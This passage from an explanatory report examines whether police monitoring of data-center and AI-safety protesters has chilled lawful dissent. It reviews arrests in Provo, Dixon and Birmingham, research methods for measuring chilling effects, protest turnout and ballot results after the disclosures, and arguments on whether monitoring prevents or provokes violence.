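The city said it had acted for public safety. Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* quotes the city manager as saying that officials received messages that included "violent and threatening language" after video of the arrest spread. Messages sent in support of Claridge may have helped keep Claridge's neighbors from speaking.

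The most violent of these arrests took place in Provo, Utah, in October, after a planning commission endorsed new rules allowing data centers. A sheriff's deputy pulled Aspen Azalea from her seat and threw her to the floor in the lobby. She told reporters she suffered a concussion (Common Dreams, *‘This Is Assault’*, 2026). The deputy wrote in an affidavit that he felt a sharp pain in his groin, as if she had kneed or kicked him (Thomas, *Utah County Planning Commission meeting disruption ends in protester’s arrest*, 2026). Azalea denies kicking him but says she shouted during the meeting. Activists who shared video of the arrest say she was quiet when he removed her. She faces misdemeanor charges of assaulting an officer, resisting arrest and disrupting a meeting.

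A case in Dixon, Illinois, is harder to dismiss as overreaction. Harley Delander called for a protest outside the home of Tom Demmer, a former state legislator whose development association had advertised land for a data center. Horowitz wrote that police had no credible evidence of planned violence. But according to court records in Shaw Local's *Dixon man’s email to LCIDA’s Demmer* (2026), an email in Delander's name told Demmer to step down "if you know what’s good for you and your family." In a separate post, Delander allegedly wrote that the only way to deal with people like Demmer was to put "the fear of god" in them.

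Delander admits calling for the protest but denies making threats. He faces three felony charges, and no outcome appears to have been reported. Police had reason to investigate those messages, but the conditions of his release require him to remove every post about Demmer, including any lawful criticism. Officials say nobody had formally proposed a data center for the site.

In Birmingham, Alabama, a lawyer for the neighborhood leader Madelyn Greene alleged in a letter that police stopped her car in retaliation for her lawsuit over a data center. BirminghamWatch's *Oxmoor leader alleges police harassment after data center lawsuit* (2026) reports that she sued the city and the developer four days before officers stopped her on her usual drive home from church, which passes the construction site. The timing is suspicious, but the letter gives only her side's account.

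All of these incidents could have happened without a fusion center's involvement. Demmer phoned the police himself, and the officers in Claremore, Emporia and Provo were responding to what happened in the room. The Claremore arrest and the Birmingham stop also came before the public knew about the monitoring. An officer could have read a bulletin by then, since Philadelphia's had been circulating since December 2025, and might have been quicker to see a loud resident as dangerous because of it. However, no arrest report citing a bulletin, or testimony from an officer, has surfaced to support this.

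There is even less evidence of other kinds of harm. No opponent of AI or data centers appears to have publicly reported a police visit, travel restriction or loss of members resulting from the disclosed reports. By contrast, two people in Maine who had been observing immigration agents stopped doing so after border officers detained them.

Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, told The Intercept that he "wouldn’t be surprised" to see police scrutinize legitimate concerns more closely, and that he hoped this would not chill discussion. His prediction is hard to check because Philadelphia's police would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether the monitoring continues.

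### How researchers measure a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or protest because they fear being watched or punished. It is hard to measure because it consists of speech and protest that did not happen. Researchers usually compare behavior before and after people learn of surveillance, or remind some survey respondents about surveillance and see whether they answer differently from the rest.

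The legal scholar Jonathon Penney used the first method in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how extensively the National Security Agency (NSA) monitored the internet. Views of the articles then fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the comparison, and kept declining.

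Penney measured what people did, which is better evidence than what they say they would do. But page views do not show why someone stopped reading. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could have temporarily raised interest in terrorism, so some of the later fall in page views might have happened without Snowden. Reading an encyclopedia in private also differs from speaking at a zoning hearing, where people expect others to see them.

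In an experiment for *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed about 250 people an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. A randomly chosen group had first read a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity. Among people who considered such surveillance justified, those who had read the reminder were less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them.

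Stoycheff assigned the reminder at random, so she could be more confident than Penney about cause and effect. But she measured only what people said they were willing to do, on one occasion, and they may behave differently when their own town is about to approve a data center. If her finding applies here, the monitoring should deter people with unpopular opinions most. Opponents of a local data center are usually in the majority, so it may deter them less than an AI safety activist whose neighbors think fears of human extinction are absurd.

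No study appears to have used either method to measure the effects of the disclosed reports, though both could work. A researcher could count the residents who spoke about data centers at meetings in Arlington and Fairfax, two counties whose meetings analysts logged, and compare the numbers before and after May 2026 with those in similar counties. Or a survey could show half its respondents a summary of the Philadelphia bulletin and ask everyone whether they would sign a petition under their own name.

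### Protests and votes after the disclosures

Opposition to data centers was already growing fast when the documents became public. According to Fortune (2026), Data Center Watch found that opposition in the first three months of 2026 matched the scale of all of 2025. By mid-June, New York had passed a statewide moratorium. Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, took this as a sign that the movement was winning in both Democratic and Republican areas.

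The largest coordinated protest came on 18 July, seven weeks after WIRED's article. Opponents held 142 demonstrations in 42 states, the first nationwide effort of its kind, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). A co-founder of HumansFirst, the group that coordinated the demonstrations, once led part of the conservative Tea Party movement. The group's role is difficult to reconcile with City Journal's description of a left-wing campaign.

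AI safety activists also kept marching. On 11 July, Stop the AI Race, which wants AI companies to agree to pause if their rivals do, led a march to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, took part, according to Boguslaw. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) put the crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reported over 200, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. The organizer, Michaël Trazzi, had counted nearly 200 at a similar protest in March.

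Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported that only dozens came when the group marched again on 17 September. The July march was larger, but it was on a Saturday and this one was on a Thursday. Crowd sizes at three marches cannot show whether anyone was afraid of the police. A photograph with Boguslaw's 20 November article shows activists protesting in Times Square the day before, at Anthropic's stock market debut.

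The clearest sign of continued opposition came on 3 November, when voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire, and Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These results rule out a general collapse of the movement, but some people may still have been deterred. Suppose 200 people plan to attend a hearing, 30 stay home after reading about police monitoring, and a rise in electricity prices brings 80 newcomers. Reporters will see 250 people and describe a growing movement, and nobody will notice the 30 who stayed home. Those 30 may include people with more to lose, such as immigrants or employees with security clearances.

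The votes are especially weak evidence about fear because ballots are secret, so someone who has become too afraid to speak at a council meeting can still vote against the data center. Attendance at hearings, petition signatures and the number of people willing to lead local groups would be better evidence, though they too would need to be compared with figures from places where people knew little about the monitoring.

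Publicity about the surveillance may also have brought some people into the movement. Boguslaw agreed with his interviewer that learning about it could unite opponents on the left and right. Horowitz's article shows that the surveillance angered at least some conservatives. If the disclosures frightened some people away and provoked others into joining, neither effect could be measured from total turnout alone.

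### Whether monitoring prevents violence or encourages it

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a Canadian professor who studies terrorism, worries that officials who silence opponents make violence more likely. He told Scripps News that when people lose legitimate ways to be heard, they "resort to political violence," and he described someone's arrest for clapping as a failure. Mauro Lubrano similarly told Goldman that the Luddites, who were English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about machines.

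A broad threat label could have the same effect if it convinces moderates that officials will treat them as extremists whatever they do. There is no known American case of this so far. The attacks of April 2026 came before the public learned of the reports, so the label cannot have provoked them. The argument is stronger for closed meetings than for bulletins, because residents know when a council stops taking comments but seldom know what an analyst has written.

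Supporters of early monitoring can reply that a few violent people do serious damage to a peaceful cause. Elmore was traveling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack on Altman's home forced her to answer questions about a man she says had little to do with her group. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of PauseAI and Stop AI, argues that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize "young, anxious followers" even when leaders never advocate violence. If she is right, someone outside these groups should watch for signs of danger.

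Local officials have also received real threats. Scripps News collected messages in which callers said leaders of Tyrone Township, Michigan, should be dismembered over a data center that did not exist. In nearby Saline Township, the treasurer resigned, citing threats. Such messages can drive people out of public life as effectively as police monitoring can, and officers should investigate them.

The groups' own rules have limits as a warning system. Stop AI says Moreno-Gama asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after getting a firm yes. The rule kept violent talk off the forum but also ended the group's contact with him several months before the attack.

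*You can't trust violence*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that movements turn violent surprisingly rarely and that nonviolence matters even more for AI than for the campaigns researchers usually study. Stop AI's members often cited the best-known research on those campaigns, in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. The essay concedes that this finding may not apply to a campaign for a pause in AI development, because the campaigns studied sought independence or a change of government. Its argument still gives activists a selfish reason to report a dangerous member.

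Activists may keep quiet about one member's threats if they think the police will open a file on the whole group. Veilleux-Lepage asks activists to guard against members who might turn violent, and asks police not to confuse those members with people who simply don't want a data center in their town.
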